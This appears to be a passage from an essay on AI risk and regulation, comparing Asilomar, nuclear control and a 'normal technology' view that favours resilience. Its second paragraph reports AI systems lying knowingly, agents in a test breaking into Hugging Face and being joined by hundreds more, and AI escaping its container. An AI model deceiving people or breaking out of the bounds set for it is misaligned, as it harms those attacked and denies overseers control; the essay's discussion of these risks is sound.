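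Biology offers an encouraging example of early action. In 1974 leading scientists asked their colleagues to pause certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and at a 1975 meeting in Asilomar, California, they agreed on safety precautions before anyone had been hurt. US authorities issued strict guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years as the experiments proved safer than feared. There were few laboratories and most depended on public money, which gave the scientists an advantage that AI regulators lack.

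The main dispute is still over how likely the catastrophes are. Prospect reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, has said current AI systems sometimes lie knowingly. In July 2026 OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and METR later found that about 700 agents had joined the attack. In *Big AI to humanity* (2026), Matthew Butterick, a lawyer who is suing several AI companies, accepts that AI can escape its container but objects to a newspaper scenario in which it goes on to design a "supervirus". He argues that such stories spread fear without pointing to realistic policies. The Hugging Face attack supports the worry about control more than the worry about mass death, and it gave people a warning they could still act on.

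In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to transform society, but at a pace determined by people and organizations. An AI system might design a drug in a day, for example, but clinical trials would still take years. Kapoor and colleagues think AI executives who promise a century of progress in a few years make the same mistake as critics who see slower AI development as the main way to stay safe, because both assume that a capable enough system will overcome every other obstacle. They accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, but they would put more effort into resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it.

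Their position builds on the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), in which Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI with electricity and the internet. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), a review of a book on global AI governance, offers some support. It argues that AI, unlike early space travel, mostly speeds up and changes activities that existing law already covers, and that some early attempts to regulate cyberspace went too far.

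The argument about slow institutions is more convincing for hospitals and courts than for chatbots at home. A hospital needs approvals, training and new procedures before AI changes how it treats patients, but a 14-year-old can start confiding in a chatbot tonight. Slow institutions did little to hold back ChatGPT's spread, so legislators have less time to respond to harms to individual users than to changes in medicine.

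The two camps also disagree about what to control. The nuclear comparison suggests keeping the most dangerous models away from people who would misuse them. Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they look for defenses that work no matter who has such a model. For instance, companies that make DNA to order can check whether a customer has requested part of a dangerous virus. Governments could require that check now, and it would be useful even if the customer had found the sequence in a textbook.
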